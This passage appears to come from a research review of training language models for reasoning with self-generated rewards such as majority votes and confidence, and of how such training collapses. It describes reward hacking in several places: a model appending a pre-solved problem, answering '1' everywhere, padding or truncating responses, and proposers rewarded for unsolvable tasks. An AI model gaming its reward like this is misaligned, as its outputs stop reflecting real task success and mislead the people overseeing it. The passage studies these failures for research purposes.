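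That 92% makes the training signal look better than it is. Suppose 5 of 32 rollouts give the most common answer, which is wrong, 2 give the correct answer, and 25 give various other wrong answers. The reward is right for those 25, or 78% of the rollouts. But the only answer with a positive advantage is wrong, and the update makes the correct answer less likely.

### Early gains with confidence rewards

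*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal et al. (2025) with the first study of entropy minimisation as a post-training method for language models. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that an entropy reward improved models of several families and sizes on mathematics and science problems. Confidence in the last few tokens of a response correlated most closely with accuracy.

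In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used self-certainty as the only reward, a method called Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems and compared three rewards. LiveCodeBench tests code writing, and CRUXEval tests whether a model can predict a program's output.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
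| Answer-key reward | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority reward | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty reward | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty did slightly worse than the other rewards in mathematics but better on code, even though none of the training problems involved code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it did better on code because it scores the whole response, not just the final answer. This advantage depended on the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the LiveCodeBench score fell to 8.1%, below its level before training.

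The method also worked on other model families. On MATH, it raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 43.6% to 47.6% and OLMo-2-7B's from 30.2% to 37.2%. Training with rewards from the answer key instead brought them to 49.4% and 37.4%.

Zhao and colleagues then used a frozen copy of the starting model to compute the self-certainty. After about 100 steps, the policy had learned to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. This raised the reward, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current policy computed the reward, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that updating the scorer prevents reward hacking.

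Later runs contradict that conclusion. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on three models, and all three improved and then declined. On Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell to zero while self-certainty kept rising. Updating the scorer may have blocked the trick with the extra problem, but it did not make self-certainty a safe reward.

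Lu and colleagues also compared the rewards using the checkpoint from each run that had the highest accuracy on held-out problems. The table gives average accuracy over 12 benchmarks.

| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| Self-certainty reward | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| Majority reward | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
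| Answer-key reward | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

Training with the majority reward came within about half a point of training with the answer key on every model. Most of the improvement in these runs therefore required little information about which answers were correct. Self-certainty did nearly as well on the two Qwen models but barely improved Llama. Choosing the checkpoints required correct answers, so these figures show the models' peak performance, not how an unsupervised run would end.

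### A long run with a majority reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues call their majority-reward method Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems: 919 older AIME problems, 12,000 from MATH, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection of competition problems. Each step used 16 problems with 32 rollouts per problem. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

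On the MATH and AIME training sets, SRT reached about the same peak test accuracy as training on the true answers. On DAPO, accuracy initially rose just as fast, but it peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about 75% of the true-answer run's final accuracy, and then fell while the true-answer run kept improving. Repeated training on the same problems cannot explain the decline, because it began about halfway through the first pass over DAPO, which takes nearly 1,100 steps at this batch size.

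The collapse was abrupt and came with the joint jump in reward and KL divergence mentioned earlier. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few unrelated words or symbols followed by the final answer 1. Early stopping with a small labelled set would have preserved the peak accuracy.

Training on MATH also led to a collapse, but only after more than two passes. In the same experiments, a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, remained stable on MATH, gave mixed results on the older AIME problems and collapsed on DAPO.

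### Why one answer to every problem earns the full reward

Rollouts that all agree earn the full majority reward even if they are wrong, so a policy that answers 1 to every problem earns as much as one that solves every problem. With three problems and ten possible answers to each, there are 1,000 ways to give one fixed answer per problem, and all of them earn the full reward even though only one is correct on all three problems.

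The convergence theorem for a single problem predicts that the model will settle on its first majority answer for each problem, which does not explain why it settled on the same answer everywhere. To behave as the theorem predicts, the model would have to become consistent on thousands of unrelated problems, including hard ones on which its rollouts rarely agree. Learning the single habit of always answering 1 makes its rollouts agree on all of them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* argues that training should be expected to reach this solution when it is easier than learning the task.

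The answer 1 plausibly spreads across problems through the model's shared parameters. On problems where 1 already wins the vote, each update makes 1 more likely, and some of this effect carries over to other problems. If the leading answer to a hard problem has only 15% of the votes, 1 needs just over 15% to replace it, and training on that problem then reinforces 1 as well. This chain reaction would explain the sudden jump in reward and the earlier collapse on DAPO, where the problems are harder.

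The reasoning also broke down because a majority reward depends only on the final answer. Once the model answers 1 to every problem, the words before the answer no longer affect the reward, so they can drift into nonsense.

Only the KL penalty opposes this drift, and here it was weak. With $\beta=0.001$, raising the average reward from 0.6 to 1 improves the training objective unless it adds more than 400 to the KL divergence. A response of ten tokens, each with a probability of one in 100,000 under the starting model, adds at most about 115.

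### Five rewards on the same model

He and colleagues tested whether better settings or a different reward would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five rewards: majority voting, self-certainty, entropy, the average log-probability per token, and the probability of the whole response. With the majority-voting reward, accuracy on AIME and AMC at first matched or exceeded what training with an answer key achieved, but later fell while the reward kept rising.

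They then varied four settings, one at a time, for each reward. The table shows the results for the majority reward.

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 and 0.8 led to early, unstable convergence. 1.2 stayed stable longer than 1.0 but reached a lower peak. |
| Mini-batch size | With one problem per update, the model collapsed within 20 steps. Using the whole batch of 64 was most stable. |
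| KL penalty | $\beta=0.005$ delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. |
| Rollouts per problem | With 32, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With 8 or fewer, it remained stable for a full pass. |

Small mini-batches cause problems because the model makes many updates before it generates new responses and rewards, so the last updates use rewards based on an outdated policy's responses. A larger group of rollouts gives a more reliable vote, but He et al. suggest that it also strengthens the push towards the majority answer, so the model becomes certain sooner.

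Among the other rewards, a temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse for entropy, log-probability and whole-response probability, but made self-certainty perform worse. Mini-batch size and the number of rollouts hardly affected self-certainty.

Finally, He and colleagues combined the most stable settings in a longer run. The model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. They conclude that settings determine when a model collapses, not whether it does.

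The evidence for this is strong for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and less complete for other models. With a majority reward, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger reasoning model, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout its run, though it might have collapsed later. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

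### Short answers, repetition and gradual decline

The five rewards failed in three ways, and their formulas explain two of them well.

When the reward is the probability the model assigns to its whole response, training can favor very short answers, because every additional token lowers that probability. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a reward of 0.12, while five tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give 0.33. The shorter response gets the higher reward even though the model is less confident in every token. In He and colleagues' run, responses became too short to contain useful reasoning. Zhao and colleagues saw the same collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-3B with the logarithm of this probability as the reward.

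**Repetition.** Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes the penalty on length but creates a new problem. Suppose a solution of 50 tokens has an average log-probability of −0.30. If the model adds 200 tokens of repetitive text, each with a log-probability of −0.01, the average improves to

$$\frac{50\times(-0.30)+200\times(-0.01)}{250}=-0.068$$

Repetitive padding can greatly increase a self-certainty or entropy reward without improving the solution, because both rewards average over tokens and repeated text is easy to predict. Both rewards led to such padding in He and colleagues' runs. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with an entropy reward, it ended up producing the same character for every prompt. With entropy, the larger Qwen2.5-3B reached about the same peak as with self-certainty but then declined steadily.

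Majority voting and self-certainty declined gradually. They lasted longest and did not collapse within the first pass. A majority reward does not depend on wording, so a model gains nothing directly from shortening or padding its response. The model can still collapse by giving the same answer to every question, as it did in the SRT run.

The formula for self-certainty explains less of the slow decline. He and colleagues argue that rewarding distance from a uniform distribution sharpens the policy less aggressively than rewarding probability directly. But repetitive text also produces sharply peaked distributions, so it should earn high self-certainty too. Accuracy fell to zero in Lu and colleagues' runs, which suggests that the slow decline was not a general property of this reward.

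Lu and colleagues also found that the effect depends on which tokens the reward covers. Rewarding certainty only on the most certain tenth of tokens produced quick gains and then a steep decline, while rewarding it only on the least certain tenth preserved more of the early improvement, a difference hidden by an average over the whole response.

### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a log-probability reward in separate runs on 25 MATH-500 problems. The model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident, but its greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong.

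Whether the highest-reward rollout was correct largely predicted whether a problem improved or got worse. On the two problems that improved, that rollout was usually correct, even though the greedy answer was wrong at first. On the one that got worse, it alternated between correct and incorrect.

Training on wrong answers can still help with other problems. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong and trained the model on each one separately. In every case, the greedy answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. The model had also improved on these two problems when trained on them directly, so its confidence already favoured correct responses to them. The experiment shows that such transfer is possible, but not how common it is.

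In a second experiment, He et al. selected 32 DAPO problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They then trained the model on these problems, rewarding agreement with the majority answer. After the first 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on every training problem, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

The idea that wrong votes cancel out while correct votes add up cannot explain this result, because there were almost no correct votes. The model must have learned something more general than the answers, such as how to present a solution or how to commit to its most likely line of reasoning.

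### Why accuracy rises at first

One explanation, which He et al. attribute to Zhang et al. (2025), is that training teaches the model to finish its answers in the expected format. Zhang et al. also argue that the later decline comes from suppressing uncertain transitional words that support reasoning. Several results fit the explanation about format. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B responded to Zhao et al.'s prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. Self-certainty training raised its score to 71.1%, and training with the answer key raised it to 74.7%. The model could not have learned that much arithmetic from its own confidence, so it must already have had most of the ability. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* similarly attributes its largest gains, on the Qwen2.5-Math models, to starting scores near zero caused by poor instruction following.

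The speed of improvement supports the same conclusion. With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B reached 81.1% on GSM8K after ten updates and finished at 79.2%.

TTRL's results by difficulty suggest that format mattered there too. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those in the middle level. A lack of mathematical knowledge would not explain that order. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072, so many were probably cut off. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the model solved 71.2% of these problems.

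Format cannot easily explain all the gains. TTRL raised DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 51.7% to 69.2%, even though the model had already been trained extensively in reasoning and had room for responses of about 32,000 tokens.

Sharpening of correct knowledge could account for such cases, because a model that often finds the right answer can learn to give it more consistently. The difficulty results support this, since the gain shrank from 45 points on the easiest problems to 17 on the hardest, where the model's preferred answers are less likely to be right. Later single-problem runs by He and colleagues confirm that training mostly strengthens existing preferences. But the gains beyond the starting majority vote show that sharpening must also carry over between problems, as it did in the runs that trained on wrong answers.

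More troublingly, the reward may hardly matter. Shao et al. (2025) found that even random rewards improved some Qwen models. If so, a gain on one of those models is weak evidence that its votes or its confidence contained useful information. The result is surprising because a random reward is unrelated to the response, so the expected policy gradient is zero. A consistent improvement would have to come from another part of the algorithm, such as the clipping of updates.

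When Zhao and colleagues gave each response from Qwen2.5-3B a reward of 0 or 1 at random, performance deteriorated severely, so their test did not reproduce the effect. This suggests that self-certainty did provide a useful signal for that model. The test does not refute the finding for other Qwen models, particularly those specialised in mathematics. Gains outside the Qwen family are therefore more informative. TTRL raised the MATH-500 score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.9% to 61.6%, and that of Ministral-8B-Instruct from 52.4% to 57.8%.

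Some models may also have seen benchmark problems during their original training, so sharpening could simply bring out memorised answers. Two results suggest that memorisation does not explain all of the gains. OLMo-2, whose training data are public, gained about as much from self-certainty as from the answer key. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was released before the AIME 2025 competition took place, yet training it on MATH with SRT improved its AIME 2025 results about as much as training it on true answers.

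## Why do more training problems make collapse more likely?

A majority reward that causes collapse when a model trains on thousands of problems can be harmless when it trains on a few dozen. The convergence theorems do not explain this difference, because they treat each problem separately and so predict the same outcome for 30 problems as for 17,000.

### The same number of updates on 32 to 16,384 problems

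He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority reward on random subsets of the DAPO problems. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so problems in smaller subsets repeated more often.

| Problems in the subset | Visits to each problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | about 38 | Reward hacking |
| 2,048 | about 9 | Reward hacking |
| 8,192 | about 2 | Reward hacking |
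| 16,384 | about 1 | Reward hacking |

They ran the three smallest sizes with three random seeds each. None of the runs on 32 problems collapsed, and all of the runs on 512 did. With 32 problems, the rollouts soon agreed almost completely, but the share of correct answers stayed high.

Correct votes do not seem to explain why training on small sets is stable. The earlier run on 32 problems where the majority answer was wrong did not collapse either, although the model became more and more consistent in its wrong answers. Those problems were not typical, however, because the model's answers to each one were fairly consistent from the start.

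Their explanation is local overfitting. With 32 problems, the model can learn a separate answer to each one through small changes that don't affect its general behaviour, whereas thousands of problems require changes throughout the network. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512.

This is weak evidence. They measured the divergence on the training problems, so it does not show how much the model changed elsewhere. The numbers also look like averages per token, because raising an answer's share of the rollouts from 50% to 100% takes a divergence of at least 0.69 over the whole response, far more than 0.057. And if the changes had been purely local, training on 32 wrong answers would not have improved accuracy on other problems.

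He and colleagues also compared four whole datasets, training for one pass on each. The two largest, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, led to clear reward hacking, while those with about 8,000 and 17,000 did not. One pass through a larger dataset also involves more updates, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of more problems from the effect of longer training, and the runs of 600 steps are better evidence.

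### When test-time training is stable

Test sets are usually small, which may be why training directly on test problems so often works. He et al. trained the same model once on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and once on all of DAPO, using 40 problems per step each time. When the model was trained on AMC, the majority reward and the true accuracy both rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. When it was trained on DAPO, accuracy rose and then fell.

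*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports the same stability on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and suggests a reason. Once the rollouts for every problem agree, all the advantages are zero and the model stops changing. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts disagree, so training keeps pushing the model towards consistency. The fading signal also limits the benefit, and majority-vote accuracy improved only modestly over the starting model's, with larger gains on larger test sets.

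A small test set does not guarantee stability. Wang and colleagues, who separated biased votes from chance errors, applied Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote method to AIME 2025, which also has 30 problems. They report final accuracy rather than peak accuracy.

| Starting model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3% | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8% | Collapsed |
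| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0% | 15.2% |

The two models that collapsed could solve almost none of the problems. All five models improved on MATH-500, which has 500 much easier problems, and Llama rose from 40.3% to 57.4%. So these two models were more likely to collapse on 30 hard problems than on 500 easier ones.

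The difficulty of the problems, rather than their number, could explain collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* proposes that on hard problems it is easier for a model to become consistent than to become correct. When the researchers trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, the model showed no reward hacking in three passes. This held whether they selected problems by true accuracy or by the size of the majority, which needs no answer key. This subset is more than ten times the size at which He and colleagues' runs always collapsed, although the models and settings differed.

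The kind of answer may also matter. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions, each answered with a single letter from ten options. Training adjusted one small set of added parameters shared by all the questions, and the model ended up giving mostly the same letter to every question. A preference for one letter can affect every question at once, whereas numerical answers to unrelated problems have less in common.

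### A push that all problems share

Ding proposes a theory in which the number of problems, their difficulty and the parameters they share all play a part. Suppose there are $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The logit of problem $i$, which is the log-odds that the model answers +, has two parts:

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ affects every problem in the same direction, like a habit of favouring one number. The coupling $\lambda$ sets the strength of $v$'s effect.

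For three rollouts and the simplest policy gradient, the majority reward pushes a logit by $F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$ on average, the drift derived earlier, where $p$ is the probability of +. Each step draws a batch of $B$ problems and averages their updates. A given problem is in the batch with probability $B/N$, so its own parameter moves at a rate proportional to $1/N$. The shared parameter receives an update from every problem in every batch, so its rate does not shrink as $N$ grows. With learning rate $\eta$,

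$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=\eta\lambda\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average drift over all problems. The logit of each problem therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

The first term sharpens the model's output on a problem towards its most likely answer to that problem, and the second shifts its outputs on all the problems together. Adding more problems weakens only the first term.

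### Deriving the critical number of problems

Suppose half the problems start with a logit of $+a$ and half with $-a$. Their pushes on the shared parameter cancel, so $\langle F\rangle=0$ and each problem sharpens separately. Sampling noise soon disturbs this balance. If it shifts every logit by a small amount $w$ towards +, the average drift becomes

$$\langle F\rangle=\tfrac12\left[F(a+w)-F(a-w)\right]\approx F'(a)\,w$$

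and the shift changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\eta\lambda^2F'(a)\,w$$

The shift grows whenever $F'(a)$ is positive, meaning that a more confident problem pushes harder. Problems that already favoured + then push harder and those that favoured − push less hard, which increases the imbalance further. This holds while the logits lie between −1.317 and +1.317, which corresponds to a probability of + between 21% and 79%. Beyond that range, a more confident problem pushes less because its rollouts nearly always agree, so the shared shift shrinks.

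Meanwhile, each problem is sharpening out of the unstable range at the rate $da/dt=(\eta/N)F(a)$. Dividing the growth rate of the shift by this speed removes time from the equations:

$$\frac{d\ln w}{da}=\lambda^2N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}$$

Integrating from the starting logit $a_0$ to the edge of the range, $a^*=1.317$, gives the total amplification of the shift on a logarithmic scale:

$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\,G,\qquad G=\ln\frac{F(a^*)}{F(a_0)}$$

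Collapse occurs if the shift becomes large enough to reverse the problems that favoured the other answer. This requires $\Lambda$ to exceed a critical value $\Lambda_c$, which depends only logarithmically on the size of the initial noise. The critical number of problems is therefore

$$N_c=\frac{\Lambda_c}{\lambda^2G}$$

Take a starting logit of 0.5, which means that the model gives its preferred answer 62% of the time. Then $F(0.5)=0.0576$, $F(a^*)=0.0962$ and $G=0.514$. Ding's simulations put $\Lambda_c$ at about 2.6. With a coupling of 0.1,

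$$N_c=\frac{2.6}{0.1^2\times0.514}\approx 506$$

This is close to the 512 problems at which He and colleagues saw collapse, but the match means little, because Ding chose the coupling of 0.1 rather than measuring it in a language model. A coupling of 0.05 would give about 2,000 problems, and 0.2 would give about 130.

The equations also imply that models trained on very large problem sets should all collapse after roughly the same number of steps, even if they have seen most of the problems only once. When $N$ is far above the critical number, individual problems hardly sharpen, and the shared shift grows at a rate that does not depend on $N$. This prediction would be easier to check, and it would fit the long DAPO run, in which accuracy began to fall during the first pass.

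### Simulations of the theory

Ding simulated this model with sampled answers, majority votes and random batches. The preferred answer was correct for 80% of the problems. Below the critical number of problems, accuracy stayed near 80%. Above it, every problem ended with the same answer, so accuracy fell to 50% while the reward rose to 0.999. The chance of collapse rose from 0 to 1 as the number of problems tripled or quadrupled. Near the critical number, runs with identical settings ended differently because of early sampling noise.

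| What varied | Range | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 0.28 to 0.035 | 60 to 5,750 |
| Starting logit | 0.15 to 1.1 | 189 to 8,740 |
| Problems per batch | 8 to 128 | 355 to 765 |
| Rollouts per problem, with GRPO | 3 to 16 | 548 to 1,557 |

When every problem started outside the unstable range, no answers changed, even in runs ten times as long. A minority of uncertain problems could still cause collapse, but only in a much larger set. With 30% of the problems at a logit of 0.3 and the rest at 2.0, the critical number of problems was about 14,700.

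The critical number also depends on the optimiser. With Adam, which rescales the gradients, Ding found that $\lambda^2N_c$ was about 35. At a coupling of 0.1, the critical number would then be about 3,500, not 500. This is another reason to treat the agreement with He and colleagues as a coincidence.

More data need not be harmful if learning on one problem helps with the others. Ding added a second kind of coupling, through which sharpening one problem towards its preferred answer also sharpened the others towards theirs. When this coupling had a strength of 0.05, half that of the harmful coupling, no run collapsed with up to 32,768 problems.

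### Tests on a small Transformer

The simulations assume the coupling that the theory describes. To test the theory on real networks, Ding trained two-layer Transformers to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After some training with labels, the networks were right 82% to 92% of the time. Ding then trained them further with a majority reward.

In one version of the network, Ding removed the shared push by running each input twice, the second time with its two halves swapped, and subtracting one output from the other. This cancelled anything that raised both outputs equally. None of the 168 runs with this version collapsed. When Ding added back an adjustable push shared by all inputs, 335 of the 336 runs at the two highest strengths collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared push can cause collapse, at least in a small network with two answers.

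As expected, the ordinary network collapsed more often when it trained on more problems. With one of the starting networks, none of six runs collapsed on 16 problems, and all six collapsed on 512 or more. Sampling answers at a higher temperature, which made the network less certain, also led to more collapses.

The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Before each set of runs, Ding used a matrix called the neural tangent kernel to measure how strongly an update on one problem changed the answers to others, and put these values into the simulation. The predicted chance of collapse was on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases, slightly worse than the 73% that would have come from always predicting collapse. The simulation ranked runs by risk fairly well but underestimated the risk, predicting an average 46% chance of collapse when 71% of the runs collapsed. For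 one starting network, it predicted almost no collapse, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

The simulation's errors were nearly all failures to predict collapse. In 43 cases, it predicted stability but most runs collapsed, while the opposite happened once. One cause is that the couplings change during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the first pass through the data. But the couplings were fairly steady in the ordinary networks, so this does not explain the errors there.

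### How well the theory fits language models

Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the evidence for the theory at that scale is indirect. The theory explains why unrelated problems end up with the same answer, which is the most puzzling feature of collapse. It also fits the stable run on 32 wrong majorities, because correctness does not appear in its equations. It allows for collapse on very small sets when the model is nearly undecided, as it probably was on AIME 2025. For the same reason, training on the easiest third of DAPO should be safer.

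Gradient measurements by Wilson and colleagues show that problems interact strongly in real models. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small gradient step on one problem affected the output for that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as strongly as a step on a different problem did. In Ding's example with $\lambda=0.1$, the ratio would be about 100. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because Wilson and colleagues measured the size of the change in the output, while Ding's coupling counts only the part that moves all the answers the same way, and changes in unrelated directions largely cancel.

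A small part of the error does not cancel across steps. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors in the majority-vote update at nine successive steps. The average cosine between them was 0.030 (0 would mean unrelated directions), compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the updates from true answers. The errors therefore added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. In Ding's theory, a collapse starts from a weak shared component like this one, but nine steps are too few to show whether it grows.

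Based on their results, Wilson et al. recommend nearly the opposite: fresh and diverse problems, because errors could accumulate when a model revisits the same ones. The experiments by He et al. do not support this as a way to avoid collapse, since models in the stable runs trained on each problem hundreds of times. The two recommendations may apply to different stages of training. Diverse problems make the early updates more accurate, but a large supply of undecided problems leaves more time for a shared habit to take over.

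Another result fits the theory less well. In Ding's simulations, larger groups of rollouts made training safer, but He and colleagues found that a language model collapsed earlier with 16 or 32 rollouts per problem than with 8. Ding adjusted the learning rate so that groups of different sizes learned at similar speeds, which could explain the difference. Even so, the theory does not account for the language model's earlier collapse.

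### Differences between starting models

He et al. trained 11 models from the Qwen and Llama families on DAPO and found large differences in stability. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, while others had been trained further on mathematics, worked examples or following instructions.

All the Llama models eventually collapsed, first the base model and then the versions trained on mathematics, worked examples and instructions, in that order. The version trained on worked examples improved before it collapsed. Among the smaller Qwen2.5 models, those trained on mathematics or on a stronger model's reasoning stayed stable, with majority rewards between 0.3 and 0.6. For the base and instruction-tuned versions, the majority reward reached 1 by step 180. Fine-tuning helped in most cases, but instruction tuning did not protect Qwen.

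He et al. conclude that Qwen models are fundamentally more stable than Llama models. Size may explain part of this difference, because most of the Llama models had 8 billion parameters and most of the Qwen models had less than 2 billion. Within each family, the larger model collapsed sooner. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter version. The model generation also matters, as Qwen3 models were more stable than Qwen2.5 models.

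Ding's theory could explain why base models collapse early. They start with higher entropy, so they may be undecided on more problems. But He and colleagues measured entropy over tokens, and a model can vary its wording while being certain of its answer. The effect of size is harder to explain. If larger models are more certain of their answers, the theory predicts that they will last longer, unless their problems are also more strongly coupled.

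### Using collapse to choose a model

He et al. used these differences to test how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers. They train the model on majority rewards, and call the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% the Model Collapse Step.

They tested it on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Models that took longer to collapse also improved more on AIME 2024 after one pass of training on DAPO with true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. That measure also fails on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses often enough will eventually choose the right option.

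To save time, He and colleagues used settings that speed up collapse, with one problem per update. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same. The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, or 662 in total. They estimate that this took 1.19 billion tokens, and that training all seven on true answers takes 6.66 billion, 5.6 times as many. Both estimates assume that every response reaches the limit of about 7,000 tokens, so the actual saving could be larger or smaller.

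The correlation is based on only seven models, whose collapse steps fall into two clusters, one from 14 to 22 and the other from 112 to 195. Much of it could come from the difference between the clusters, and we would then learn little from the test about models within the same cluster. Finding the collapse step also requires an answer key, because He and colleagues define it by reward accuracy. They describe the test as needing no correct answers, but that is true only of the training.

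## What happens when the model also writes its own problems?

In nearly all the experiments so far, the problems came from a fixed source, and training changed only the answers and their rewards. In proposer-solver training, a language model also writes the problems, so they can change during training too. The model acts as a proposer when it writes a problem and as a solver when it answers one. The two roles can share one set of parameters or belong to two copies of the same starting model.

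Having a model write its own problems is attractive because the supply is unlimited and the problems can get harder as the solver improves. To encourage harder problems, systems usually reward the proposer for tasks that the current solver sometimes fails. But a solver also fails on a question that has no answer, so the proposer can earn a high reward for broken tasks too. A system therefore needs a good way to keep broken tasks out of training.

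### Checking tasks by running code

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to both propose and solve programming tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several examples. A proposed program enters training only if it runs without error, avoids a list of unsafe packages and gives the same output when run twice.

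If the solver's average success rate on a task is $\bar r$, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\bar r=0\text{ or }\bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75, while one it always fails earns nothing. Python also checks the solver's answers, so the solver's reward is verifiable. Only the tasks and the proposer's reward depend on the changing model.

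Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on code and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Larger models gained more. The 3B model levelled off on tasks like those it trained on, while the 7B and 14B models kept improving beyond 200 steps.

### Checking tasks by majority vote

Most mathematical questions are not programs that a computer can simply run. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used the solver's own votes instead. They started with two copies of one model and trained them in turn. For each question, the solver gives ten answers, and $\hat p$ is the share that match the most common one. The proposer earns

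$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. Before the penalty, a question on which five of ten answers agree earns 1, and one on which eight agree earns 0.4. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions. Those with three to seven matching answers go into the solver's training set, with the majority answer as the label.

The *R-Zero* project page reports that Qwen3-8B-Base's average mathematics score rose from 49.2% to 54.7% in three rounds, with most of the gain in the first. Qwen3-4B-Base also improved for three rounds but declined in the fourth. The table compares that run with a version in which one model played both roles.

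| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models: mathematics score | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |
| Two models: correct labels | | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |
| One model: mathematics score | 42.6% | 47.3% | 47.0% | 45.6% | 43.9% |
| One model: correct labels | | 63.4% | 46.6% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

Sharing parameters brought the decline forward by two rounds. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

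Smaller models also declined sooner, and a 0.6B model peaked after one round. Wrong labels do not fully explain when a model starts to decline. The 0.6B model got worse in its second round, when about 53% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model still improved in its third round, when 49% were correct.

In *SeRL*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the model examples from 500 human-written problems and from its own earlier problems, and asked for new ones. They did not reward the model for proposing problems. Filters removed problems that were too similar to existing ones, too long or short, or dependent on pictures. Another filter kept only problems on which the majority answer had 20% to 80% of the votes. The model then trained on majority rewards.

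Over three rounds of 7,500 problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 47.6% to 52.6%. In rounds four to six, it stayed between 52.0% and 52.7%. By comparison, one round of training on 7,500 human-written problems with true answers brought accuracy to 49.7%.

Without the agreement filter, accuracy fell to 11.6%, and the model gave 0 as its final answer even when its reasoning was correct. This is the usual failure of the majority reward, and here it began after about 100 steps.

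### How the questions deteriorate

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. In their evaluation, the mathematics score rose from 46.2% to 49.1% in round three and then fell to 34.6% by round ten.

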